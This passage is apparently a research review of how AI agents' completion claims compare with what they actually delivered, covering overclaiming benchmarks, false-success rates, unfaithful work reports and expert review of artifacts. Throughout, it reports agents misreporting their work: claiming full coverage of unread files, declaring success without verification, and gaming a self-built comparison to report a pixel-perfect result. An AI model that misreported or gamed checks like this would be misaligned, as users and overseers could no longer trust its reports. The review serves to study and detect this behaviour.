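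The checks may also have discouraged exploration, which included modifying structures and estimating in advance how much computing a plan would need, but the difference in exploratory acts could easily be chance (p = 0.14). A few prolific agents could account for the large gap in modified structures, since only three agents with the checks and five without built any.

### One bad file, chosen fifteen times

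Fifteen of the sixteen agents named the same entry as the best material, a copper framework called BSF-71 with a capacity of about 207. Kim had excluded this entry from the answer key before launch because its file was missing part of the crystal. According to the logs, the other agent never encountered either of the entry's two files.

The missing part was the material's negative ions. Each copper ion in BSF-71 has a charge of +2, and the organic links between the copper ions are neutral. Clusters of twelve boron and twelve chlorine atoms balance the copper, and each cluster has a charge of −2. Lingyao Wang, Tao Jiang and colleagues, the chemists who made the material, found that these clusters bind so weakly that solvent molecules or hydroxyl groups attach to the copper instead (*Supramolecular Cu(ii)–dipyridyl frameworks featuring weakly coordinating dodecaborate dianions for selective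 gas separation*, 2021). The Crystallography Open Database's *Information card for entry 7241528* (2020) describes a crystal from the same paper, most likely BSF-71, with twelve boron and twelve chlorine atoms for every copper atom.

Without the clusters, the file has large gaps where they should be. RASPA treated the gaps as empty pores and filled them with methane.

Files like this usually go wrong during cleaning. Published crystal structures often include solvent, and the software that removes it before a simulation can remove ions by mistake. *Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry* (Chung and Lah, 2026) describes two ways this happens. Some older programs kept the largest connected group of atoms and deleted everything else. Others check loose pieces against a list of known ions, but miss an ion if disorder in the crystal changes its apparent number of atoms. In one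 zinc framework, cleaning removed positive ions, leaving the zinc with an apparent charge of +3 instead of +2. Something similar probably happened to BSF-71, since its clusters aren't attached to the copper.

The file had also passed automatic checks before any agent saw it. Zhao and colleagues labelled a structure "computation-ready" only if it passed two validators, one of which checks for missing ions. They acknowledged that the classification was imperfect.

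### A reproducible calculation on an invalid object

The agents' answer would pass most of the checks described earlier for files and artifact chains:

| Question about the BSF-71 result | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the simulation produce the expected files? | yes |
| Did the input match the frozen database? | yes |
| Can a reader trace the capacity back to its input? | yes |
| Does a fresh run give the same capacity? | yes |
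| Does the input describe the crystal that chemists made? | **no** |

Kim had calculated 207.17 ± 1.24 for this entry before launch, and a run in the trial phase gave 206.4. The number was correct for the amount of methane that would fit into the crystal described in the file, but no such crystal exists, because it would have a charge of +2 for every copper atom.

The simulation couldn't reveal this problem because Kim's protocol treated methane as a single uncharged particle and left out electrical forces, a common simplification for methane. An impossible charge on the framework therefore had no effect on the calculation.

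Adding up the charges would have exposed the fault. Kim did this for the whole database before launch and flagged 406 entries, about 3%, as inconsistent. Most were too dense to hold much methane, but six had unusually large pores, and Kim excluded those from the answer key. The agents received neither the list nor the tool that produced it, though they could write their own analysis tools. The enforced sanity checks on structures didn't lead any agent to the missing ions.

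Six bad files among 12,499 matter because missing atoms create pore space, which raises the score, so a search for the highest capacity selects for them. Earlier screening studies have had similar trouble. Chung and Lah report that when White and colleagues re-examined the top candidates from eight such studies, 52% were chemically invalid.

A stronger check would compare the file with the paper that first reported the crystal. Kim's group had already built a system for this, *LitMOF* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2025), in which language-model agents read the original paper, work out what the crystal should contain, and compare this with the database file atom by atom. For BSF-71, the paper's formula has twelve boron atoms per copper atom and a file without the clusters has none, so the comparison should fail immediately. The system repaired 9,277 structures that had been unusable for simulation, but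 it needs access to the papers, and a model has to read them correctly.

### Doubts about the wrong thing

Several agents noticed something odd about BSF-71. Its capacity of 207 was a warning, since it was above the range Kim considered credible. The agents questioned the calculation and reran it. Getting the same number ruled out a random error in the simulation but not a fault in the file, which none of the agents questioned.

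This differs from a more common failure, in which an agent finds a critical problem while reviewing its own work but reports its original conclusion anyway. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, found this in 82.5% of 800 runs by research agents. The figure comes from a model's judgments, and Fei and colleagues are less confident about this group of failures than about others. They suggest that a harness could refuse the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. That wouldn't have helped here, because Kim's agents did act on their doubts and a successful rerun would have seemed to resolve them.

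Fei and colleagues also argue for scoring a run's artifacts, because the evidence against most false claims is already in the agent's own folder. But the report on BSF-71 agreed with the simulation output. The input file contradicted the chemistry, so an evaluator would have needed to know what the crystal should contain to notice the problem.

### Why agreement among copies added so little

Fifteen matching answers look like strong confirmation, but all fifteen agents used the same model and the same faulty file. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much repeated answers from one model help in a simpler setting. They asked 15 small open models to estimate quantities, and split the error of each answer into three parts:

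error = *μ* + *c* + *u*

Here *μ* is the model's average bias, *c* is the additional error it makes every time on a particular question, and *u* varies randomly from one attempt to the next. Averaging many answers shrinks *u* but leaves *μ* and *c* unchanged.

If *ρ* is the share of the variation in error that comes from *c*, then *N* answers are worth *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a median *ρ* of 0.906, so thirty answers are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. These numbers don't apply to Kim's agents, which were far more capable and could run simulations. But the missing ions acted like *c*, because they raised the answer by about the same amount in every run.

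Using different models might help a little. By the same formula, thirty answers from different models were equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they share a developer or architecture, and also if they are more accurate. Kim proposes repeating the experiment with a second model. That model might be more likely to flag BSF-71, but it would still start from the same faulty file. The original paper would be a more independent source than another model.

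### What the agents found among the sound materials

Agreement among the agents was more reliable for the rest of the database. Some agents screened about 100 structures and others about 5,000, yet they arrived at much the same group of leading materials, with capacities near 200. Eleven of the sixteen reported the best material that Kim had not excluded.

Kim tested these findings with a separate calculation on 2,344 of the remaining structures, of which 1,497 were chosen at random and 847 mainly for their large pores. The nine structures with the highest capacities had all appeared in at least one agent's report, which is impressive given that each agent could run only a small part of a full search. A better material could still turn up, because Kim hadn't finished the calculations for the whole database.

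If Kim had removed the six faulty entries beforehand, the agents would probably have looked like excellent researchers. Kim also calculated that if a user ran only three of the sixteen, there would be a 98% chance that at least one would report the best sound material, but at least two would always name BSF-71.

Eight agents also designed new materials, which the instructions allowed but didn't require. They removed one of two interlocking networks, stripped water from metal atoms, or added methyl groups, and simulated the results. The agents didn't let the altered structures settle into a stable shape or test whether they would hold together, so these designs are only hypotheses. Some designs started from BSF-71, so they were missing the same ions from the start.

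### Too few agents to detect better answers

The experiment was unlikely to show that the checks improved correctness, even if they did. Suppose unchecked agents always choose the faulty entry. With eight agents in each group, at least five checked agents would have to avoid it for Fisher's exact test to give a p-value below 0.05. Even if the checks gave each agent a 50% chance of avoiding it, five or more would do so only 36% of the time. Kim's comparison gave a p-value of 1.0, which is compatible with checks that do nothing and with checks that help somewhat.

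Kim alone designed the study, ran it and analysed the results. Kim fixed the plan in advance and scored the reports by mechanical rules, which reduces the room for bias, but grouped the agents' search strategies afterwards without a second reader. The transcripts identify the model only as "claude-opus-5", so Kim can't guarantee that its weights stayed the same throughout. A fault with a shared folder also delivered one agent's files to two others. Leaving out both recipients hardly changes the results, with thirteen of the remaining fourteen agents still choosing BSF-71 and fresh-run reproduction at 7 of 7 against 1 of 7.

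A more serious limit is that the experiment had only one task, and one faulty entry decided nearly every answer. Running more agents would show more precisely how often Claude Opus 5 is misled by BSF-71, but not how often agents miss bad inputs in general. Measuring that would require many tasks with different faults. Researchers could then require half the agents to check the inputs themselves, for example by adding up charges, and see whether more of those agents reached the right answer.

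## Completion claims compared with what agents delivered

An agent's run normally ends with a closing message, so an agent that treats its work as finished will nearly always claim completion and exit with status 0, whether or not the work is right. Few studies record exit statuses alongside verified outcomes, but several compare agents' completion claims with what the agents delivered. These comparisons indirectly measure how often runs that exit with status 0 have failed. They probably underestimate that rate, because an agent that admits failure also sends a closing message and can exit with 0.

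### Scoring the claim and the outcome separately

*Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* defines its scores using a completion claim (*C*), an external test of the artifact (*O*) and a justified refusal or stop (*R*). The scores include accepted completion, *C* × *O*; false success, *C* × (1 − *O*); and correct resolution, which is 1 if either accepted completion or *R* is 1.

An honest failure scores 0 on all of them, and so does a correct artifact that the agent never reports as finished. The researchers had counted such artifacts as correct resolutions in a trial run, but they changed the definition before the main experiment.

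The experiment used small programs with scripted actions instead of language models. One program publishes maps, and the researchers put four versions of it through 12 situations, most of which contained a fault:

| Version of the map program | Accepted completions | Justified stops | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Inspects the published map | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Retries after errors | 2 | 0 | 10 |
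| Inspects and retries | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Retrying alone made false success more common. In two situations, retrying got the program past a temporary publishing error, but the resulting map was unusable and nothing inspected it. Even the combined version accepted a readable map of the wrong place. The researchers built faults into these situations, so the counts illustrate how false success happens but can't serve as failure rates.

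*LegacyWorld* adds the condition in which a failed run leaves the system. Its 28 tasks use Windows programs, many of them for medical or office records, where a half-finished edit can do more harm than no edit. It sorts runs into four classes:

- A valid success claims completion and reaches the goal without unwanted changes.
- An invalid success claims completion but leaves a wrong record or returns a wrong value.
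- A valid failure doesn't complete the task but leaves the monitored records intact.
- An invalid failure doesn't complete the task and leaves unwanted changes behind.

The benchmark's "atomicity" score is the share of runs that end in a valid success or a valid failure. Six agents each attempted every task once, following instructions written by experts:

| Agent's model | Valid success | Valid failure | Invalid success | Invalid failure | Atomicity |
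|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 82% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 64% |

GPT-5.4 got a perfect atomicity score while finishing only one task in 28, and an agent that always stopped immediately would get the same score. Atomicity is therefore useful only alongside the number of valid successes. It is also less strict than *R*, which credits a refusal only if the task's rules permit one.

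Across the six agents, 19 of the 97 claims of success were false. In one of these runs, the agent reported that it had added a new patient and returned a plausible record, but the database held the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. A user would have to find and repair that record, whereas after an accurately reported failure the task only has to be run again. The table covers one run per task, which is too few to rank the models.

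### False success among failed runs

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The benchmark checks whether the database ends in the state the task required, and 1,730 runs failed this check. Advani then searched the agent's last message in each failed run for wording that asserts completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and for wording that admits failure or hands the customer to a person. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its last message had only the first kind of wording.

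The method labelled 616 runs as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as ambiguous. It could mislabel a truthful report of a refund if the run failed for another reason. But Advani checked 100 of the runs labelled false successes by hand and found that 92 were labelled correctly.

The share of failures that ended in a false success says little about how often a customer would meet one, since most runs succeeded:

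| Customer service domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failed runs | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state of the service independently, while in the other two domains only the agent can change the records. Agents may make fewer false claims to a customer who can check, or the customer may correct them before the conversation ends. Advani treats the effect of independent checking as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain in the data that allows it, had just 15 false successes, and has tasks that differ in other ways.

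False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often argued that the requested action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani repeated the comparison on AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated apps for shopping, music or payments. Each agent ends its run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so classifying its claim doesn't depend on wording. Agents recorded success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry. The rate was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88.2%, perhaps because the agents made few calls before declaring the task done.

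The AppWorld figure needs more caution than the tau2-bench ones. The models are old, with GPT-4o among the newest, and the figure excludes runs that stopped without writing a status. It also covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished. A status field that always has the same value, like an exit status that is always 0, is useless as evidence.

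### Judges that trust a confident ending

Advani also tested how well five language models, acting as judges, detect false successes in a sample of the tau2-bench runs. The test used AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect judgment gives 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, scoring 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's closing message and 0.58 when the message was included. The sample had only about 200 relevant runs, so that difference alone is weak evidence that closing messages mislead judges. The scores for failed runs are better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated failed runs with confident wording 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than failed runs that admitted failure.

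Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 with it. A criterion can make a judge stricter without making it better at telling good runs from bad, as in Im's experiment, where a stronger judge with the policy document caught every forbidden database change but also marked most of the correct conversations as failures.

The judges did no better on AppWorld, where they saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.37, worse than guessing, and fell to 0.27 when Advani told it that an agent that only reads data can't complete a task that requires a change. Advani thinks the judges took long, complicated lists of calls as a sign of success.

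A much simpler classifier, which Advani trained on the frequency of words and word pairs, did better, scoring 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it hadn't seen in training. If a company could review only a tenth of its runs, the classifier's choices would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's choices. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were fine.

However, the classifier also relies on surface features. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the score fell to about 0.67. For a similar classifier, adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain recovered most of the loss. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases, for both classifiers and judges. So the classifier is useful for choosing which runs to inspect, but a company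 would still need to check the database to know what happened. The judges in this test are well behind the best current models, and a newer model does much better on a related task described below.

### Reviews that skipped files

An agent's claim about its work can be false even if the deliverable is good. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents accurately report how much of a job they did. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five jobs that involve reviewing a folder of files, such as checking mathematical proofs or auditing the security of a billing service. All the files fit within each model's memory limit, and agents are instructed to report how they scoped their review.

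The researchers recorded every tool call and counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it reached the model. They then gave a judge model the agent's closing message and saved report, along with a list of which files the agent had and hadn't read. Because this judge didn't have to work out what the agent had done, its task was much easier than that of Advani's judges.

Twelve models produced 1,140 runs, and in 774 of them (67.9%) the agent left at least one file unread. Of those incomplete reviews:

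- 409 (52.8%) explicitly claimed full coverage.
- 213 (27.5%) didn't mention the gap.
- 152 (19.6%) admitted it.

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews and 54.6% of all runs. About 76% of the incomplete reviews from each of Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 were misleading, but Fable 5 left fewer reviews incomplete, so 40% of its runs were misleading, compared with 62% of Grok-4.6's. Nearly all of Fable 5's misleading reports contained an explicit false claim, while most of Grok-4.6's did not mention the gap.

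The researchers planted defects in the files to measure the harm. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 76.8%, but they warned the user to keep looking. These figures pool jobs of different difficulty, so they don't isolate the effect of skipping files.

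Agents might skip files because the job is too long for a single agent. In another 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agent to share the work with subagents or forbade it. Sharing raised the number of complete reviews. But when a review still had gaps, the final report misled the reader in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion, but they didn't test this.

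The rates probably don't carry over to ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The one-line rule, on the other hand, is lenient. The agent read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs that counted as reading every file.

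### Verified by the agent's own test

Agents often check their work before claiming success, but against tests they devised themselves. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 22 combinations of model and harness on three benchmarks, and closely examined one of them, the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness, on 63 hard command-line tasks. It failed 45 of them. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of those failures, and all 35 reports stated that it had verified every requirement.

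One task was to design a simple game console chip whose video output matches a reference image exactly. The agent didn't have the image, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the chip's output with that. It repaired the chip and cut the mismatch by a factor of more than a hundred. It then removed the remaining mismatch by comparing frame 40 of the chip's output with frame 60 of its model, and reported a pixel-perfect result. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In a different harness, the same AI model also had to build its own comparison, but it kept repairing the chip until the mismatch was gone, and passed.

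OpenJiuwen prompts the agent to re-check every requirement before it finishes. This prompt appeared in 54 of the 63 runs but didn't decide the outcome in any of the pairs that Li and colleagues compared closely. In the console task, the agent spent seven more turns repeating the same faulty comparison. New information seems to help more than a reminder. For example, RECEIPT reduced false claims by showing agents which program was waiting for input.

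Li and colleagues don't report how the 18 successful runs ended. If they all ended with the same assurance, it was false in 35 of 53 cases (66%). A user would want this figure because they see the assurance before knowing whether the run failed. It would still apply to only one combination of model and harness, with one counted run per task.

Faulty tests could also explain some of the 45 failures. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, reviewed the hardest tasks from more than 30 agent benchmarks and rejected about a third as broken. One test required log messages in a format that the instructions didn't mention. A correct solution would fail that test, and the agent's accurate claim of success would look false. Broken tasks are probably less common among easier tasks, because selecting tasks that agents rarely solve also selects broken ones.

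### How often "finished" is wrong

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of the runs that agents declared finished had failed. Its benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 tasks on copies of consumer websites. Agents attempt each task once on the normal site and once after the researchers have introduced a fault, such as a slow connection, a misleading email or a "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server. A program then checks whether the site's stored data contain all the required changes and no forbidden ones.

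On the faulty sites, between 54% and 85% of the runs that agents declared finished had failed, depending on which of six models the agent used. In 75% of the failures the researchers classified, the agent had declared the run finished even though a required change was missing. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item, received a forged success response and stopped without checking the order.

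Four of the six agents declared 99–100% of these runs finished. Their declarations gave almost no information about which runs had failed, because declared runs failed at nearly the same rate as all runs. The other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, declared only about 65% of runs finished, but more than half of those had failed too.

These rates are high partly because the researchers added faults to the sites. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 72.1% of the tasks on the normal sites. If it also declared nearly all of those runs finished, about 28% of its declarations were wrong, compared with 54% on the faulty sites. Faults this frequent would be unusual on a real website, although people coped with them fairly well. On a subset of 140 tasks, their first-attempt success rate fell from 76.4% without the faults to 66.4% with them. Yin and colleagues also count any run that the agent chose to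 end, whether or not it claimed success, so the agent may have ended some of these runs by admitting failure.

### Finished work that the agent never reports

Agents can also complete a task and fail to say so. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated houses, where an agent might have to move an object or find a lamp and switch it on. The agent sees only through its own camera and gets no signal that an action worked. It must end by reporting the state of the task before it runs out of steps.

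Their evaluation, VIGIL, gives two scores. *W* is the share of episodes in which the house ends in the required state, and *B* is the share in which the agent also reports this correctly. Two models with nearly the same *W* had very different values of *B*:

| Model | *W* (task achieved) | *B* (achieved and correctly reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |

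InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal in 399 of 1,000 episodes but ended 201 of those without any report. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were commands to move around the house. A monitor that relied on this agent's claims would record about half of its completed tasks as failures. Bob's monitoring system made a similar mistake when it rejected two good fixes because of an error status.

A small gap between *W* and *B* doesn't mean a model's reports are reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of only 4.1 percentage points, but 69.9% of all its episodes ended in a false report. The gap was small because the model completed few tasks, so it had few chances to leave a completed one unreported.

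Chen and colleagues then told the agents when an object was out of reach or something blocked their path. Most models completed more tasks with this help, but many still failed to report completing them. InternVL3.5-38B ran into far fewer obstacles, but the share of its episodes that ended without a report hardly changed. Recognising that a task is done therefore seems partly separate from being able to do it.

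Unreported success may be much rarer among agents that work with files. A coding agent can open the file it has just saved, while VIGIL deliberately withholds that kind of confirmation. The tests also ran entirely in simulation, and several of the models are old or small.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Benchmark tasks are selected, so benchmark results can't show how often agents make false claims in everyday work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They sampled sessions at random and took one report from each, which gave them 435 work reports after exclusions. One researcher compared each report with the agent's records up to that point, and another checked the result.

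Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or didn't support, and 100 contained two or more. The 37.24% figure covers more than false success, because an unfaithful claim might be a wrong number in an account of otherwise sound work.

To find out what kinds of false claim agents make, Yang and colleagues turned to 339 claims from cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the error. Some claims belong to more than one category:

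| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent counted 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a guess about why audio was silent as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as healthy using a check of the old version |

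The "Done" report shows that an agent can do real work and still falsely claim to have finished the task. The agent had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the developer wanted the result in a particular pull request, a proposal to add changes to a shared project. That request tracked a branch in a different repository, so the changes never reached it. The push succeeded, and the test and push commands presumably both returned 0.

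These categories cover only errors that users noticed and agents conceded. Users discover an overstated success when the feature doesn't work, but they can miss a wrong technical explanation for a long time. Overstated successes may therefore make up a smaller share of all errors than of those counted here.

Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at 3 messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took very long. The recorded time excludes the time users spent reading and typing between the agent's replies, so it doesn't measure human labour. It also includes time spent fixing the code, some of which would have been needed even if the agent had reported the problem honestly.

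Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% of messages sampled from other sessions. Every case began with a challenge, so the selection almost guarantees a complaint, but the figure was still 30.7% when those first challenges were excluded. Broken software may account for some of the difference, because it would annoy users even if the agent had reported it honestly.

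Yang and colleagues also built a program, FaithDetector, to find such claims automatically. It gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the agent's earlier records and a set of checks based on the four categories. They compared it with the same model given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports:

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
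| Unfaithful claims that it flagged | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 (accuracy balanced across both kinds of claim) | 93.1% | 80.4% |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", although its code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the discrepancy, which the simple request missed. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It rejected a claim that an installation command had created a certain file because the agent hadn't checked for it afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

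Even the simple request did far better than Advani's results for judges would suggest. However, these models checked individual claims against detailed records, while Advani's judges gave one verdict on a whole conversation, and GPT-6 Astra is much newer than those judges. The researchers warn that their own annotations could share the detector's errors, so its scores may be somewhat too high.

The 37.24% rate comes from SWE-chat, which covers public projects whose developers chose to log their sessions and may be missing sessions that developers abandoned. Companies with private code and stricter review could see different rates. FaithDetector also compares a report only with the agent's own records, so it would pass a truthful account of a calculation on a faulty input, such as the capacity that fifteen of Kim's agents reported for BSF-71.

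## Expert review of artifacts that pass automatic checks

An agent can report its work honestly, pass every automatic check and still deliver something the user would send back. To measure how often this happens, someone who knows the field has to judge the deliverable itself. Software researchers have reviewed each other's code this way since 2011.

### Badges for research software

Many software engineering conferences review the code and data behind the papers they accept. Under Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) policy, an artifact earns an Available badge if others can obtain it, a Functional badge if it works and a Reusable badge if others could build on it. ACM has a separate badge for results that another team has reproduced.

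Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* that the policy describes these badges but doesn't explain how to check for them, so they wrote a detailed rubric. For a Functional badge, the reviewer must set up the software, run a representative part of the work, get valid output and connect it to something in the artifact's paper. Results files that came with the artifact don't count. The reviewer may correct a file path but may not change the algorithm.

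Their agent, ArtifactCopilot, applies this rubric in fixed stages and must submit evidence before moving to the next. On 60 artifacts, it gave exactly the same badges as human reviewers 70.56% of the time, averaged over three runs. Always guessing the most common outcome would have been right 35% of the time. The human reviewers were members of the research team using the same rubric, so agreement with a real conference committee might be lower.

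The published rates imply these counts for the Functional badge, which 34 of the 60 artifacts deserved:

| Functional decisions over three runs | ArtifactCopilot | Codex with the same rubric and stages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct awards | 72 | 93 |
| Wrong awards | 1 | 16 |
| Missed awards | 30 | 9 |

When one documented way of starting the software failed, ArtifactCopilot often settled for a low score, while Codex tried others and sometimes found one that worked. But Codex was also more likely to mistake partial execution for a working artifact. Which agent is better depends on whether wrongly awarding a badge does more harm than wrongly withholding one.

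Most of the remaining disagreements with human reviewers arose once the software was running. The agents had trouble deciding whether an output supported a claim in the paper and whether a demonstration showed real reuse or only a small variation on the original.

Reproducing a result involves a similar judgment. Baek and Pradel (2026), in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, built an agent that writes a script to regenerate a table from a paper. The system reruns the script in a fresh container and compares the numbers with those in the paper. A language model then examines the method, because some scripts had only copied a results file that came with the artifact. The agent succeeded on 44 of the 60 tables tested, and the researchers had already confirmed that all 60 were reproducible.

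### Programs that run but do little of the job

*AgentSWE* has coding agents build other agents, then runs each finished agent on cases its builder never saw. Automatic gates give zero to any execution that doesn't start, runs out of time or leaves no readable deliverable. Of 270 executions by agents built from scratch, 157 failed a gate, nearly always because of an error exit or a timeout.

A model then scores each of the other 113 on a 100-point scale, using a rubric based on the user's requirements. Serious faults cap the score. For example, a PDF translator that leaves a quarter of the text untranslated can score at most 35, and one that repeatedly corrupts formulas or values can score at most 40.

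Of the 113 executions, 33 hit a ceiling, but the other 80 were not necessarily acceptable. The published task scores imply that all 113 averaged only about 27 out of 100. In another part of the benchmark, where builders extend existing products, one documentation agent passed every gate but left four of its five required output categories empty in every unseen case.

A model from the same family as one of the builders gave these scores, so they are weaker evidence than a human review. But the scores would have to be very far off for work that averaged 27 to be good.

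### Patches that pass tests but stay vulnerable

Ordinary tests can easily miss security flaws because they usually check that a program handles normal input correctly. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave seven agent systems 150 Python tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing a known vulnerability. This produced 1,030 usable runs.

The researchers ran a security scanner on each patch that parsed and passed the available functional checks. They also scored these patches for dangerous combinations, such as user input reaching a command that the program executes. These two steps flagged 252 patches, and manual review confirmed a security flaw in 170 of them.

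In one task, the program built a shell command from user input, which let an attacker add their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless input.

The agent left out a necessary defence in 82 of the 170 cases. In 52, it introduced a new vulnerability, such as a password written directly into the code. In the remaining 36, it added a defence that an attacker could get around, and these cases had the highest average risk score of the three groups.

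The 170 confirmed cases are 16.5% of the runs, but this isn't a failure rate for agents in general. Bai and colleagues chose some tasks because they were likely to reveal particular kinds of failure, and all seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model. The true number of flawed patches in these runs could also be higher, because nobody manually reviewed the patches that the scanners passed.

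Some of the systems included a reviewer agent, which often approved the flawed patch. The study confirmed only flaws that remained at the end, so it can't show how many others the reviewer agents caught.

### What maintainers would merge

Open-source maintainers decide whether to merge proposed changes into their projects. The evaluation nonprofit METR asked four of them to review agents' patches for issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers 95 issues from three projects and patches from five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

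The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% became 50%. The published figures imply that, before this adjustment, the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Even after it, they would have rejected roughly half of those patches.

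The maintainers said they rejected patches mainly because they didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or had poor code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases where a passing patch hadn't fixed the issue. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't treat the results as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well behind the best models.

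FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, holds more recent models to a similar standard, which is whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark combines hidden tests with a maintainer-written rubric covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. With a rubric written in advance, maintainers don't need to read every patch, but the rubric may miss faults they didn't foresee.

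Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison the following month, at 49.1%, but still fell short on about half of the tasks. This score isn't directly comparable with METR's figure because the tasks are different and the score also counts patches that failed the tests.

### Tests that reject correct work

Automatic tests can also fail a patch that a maintainer would accept. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives this as one reason to stop using SWE-bench Verified. The company had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve. The blog Useful Machines reports that 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026)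 describes the two main types of fault. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular function names that the instructions never mentioned, and in 18.8% they checked for unrelated features.

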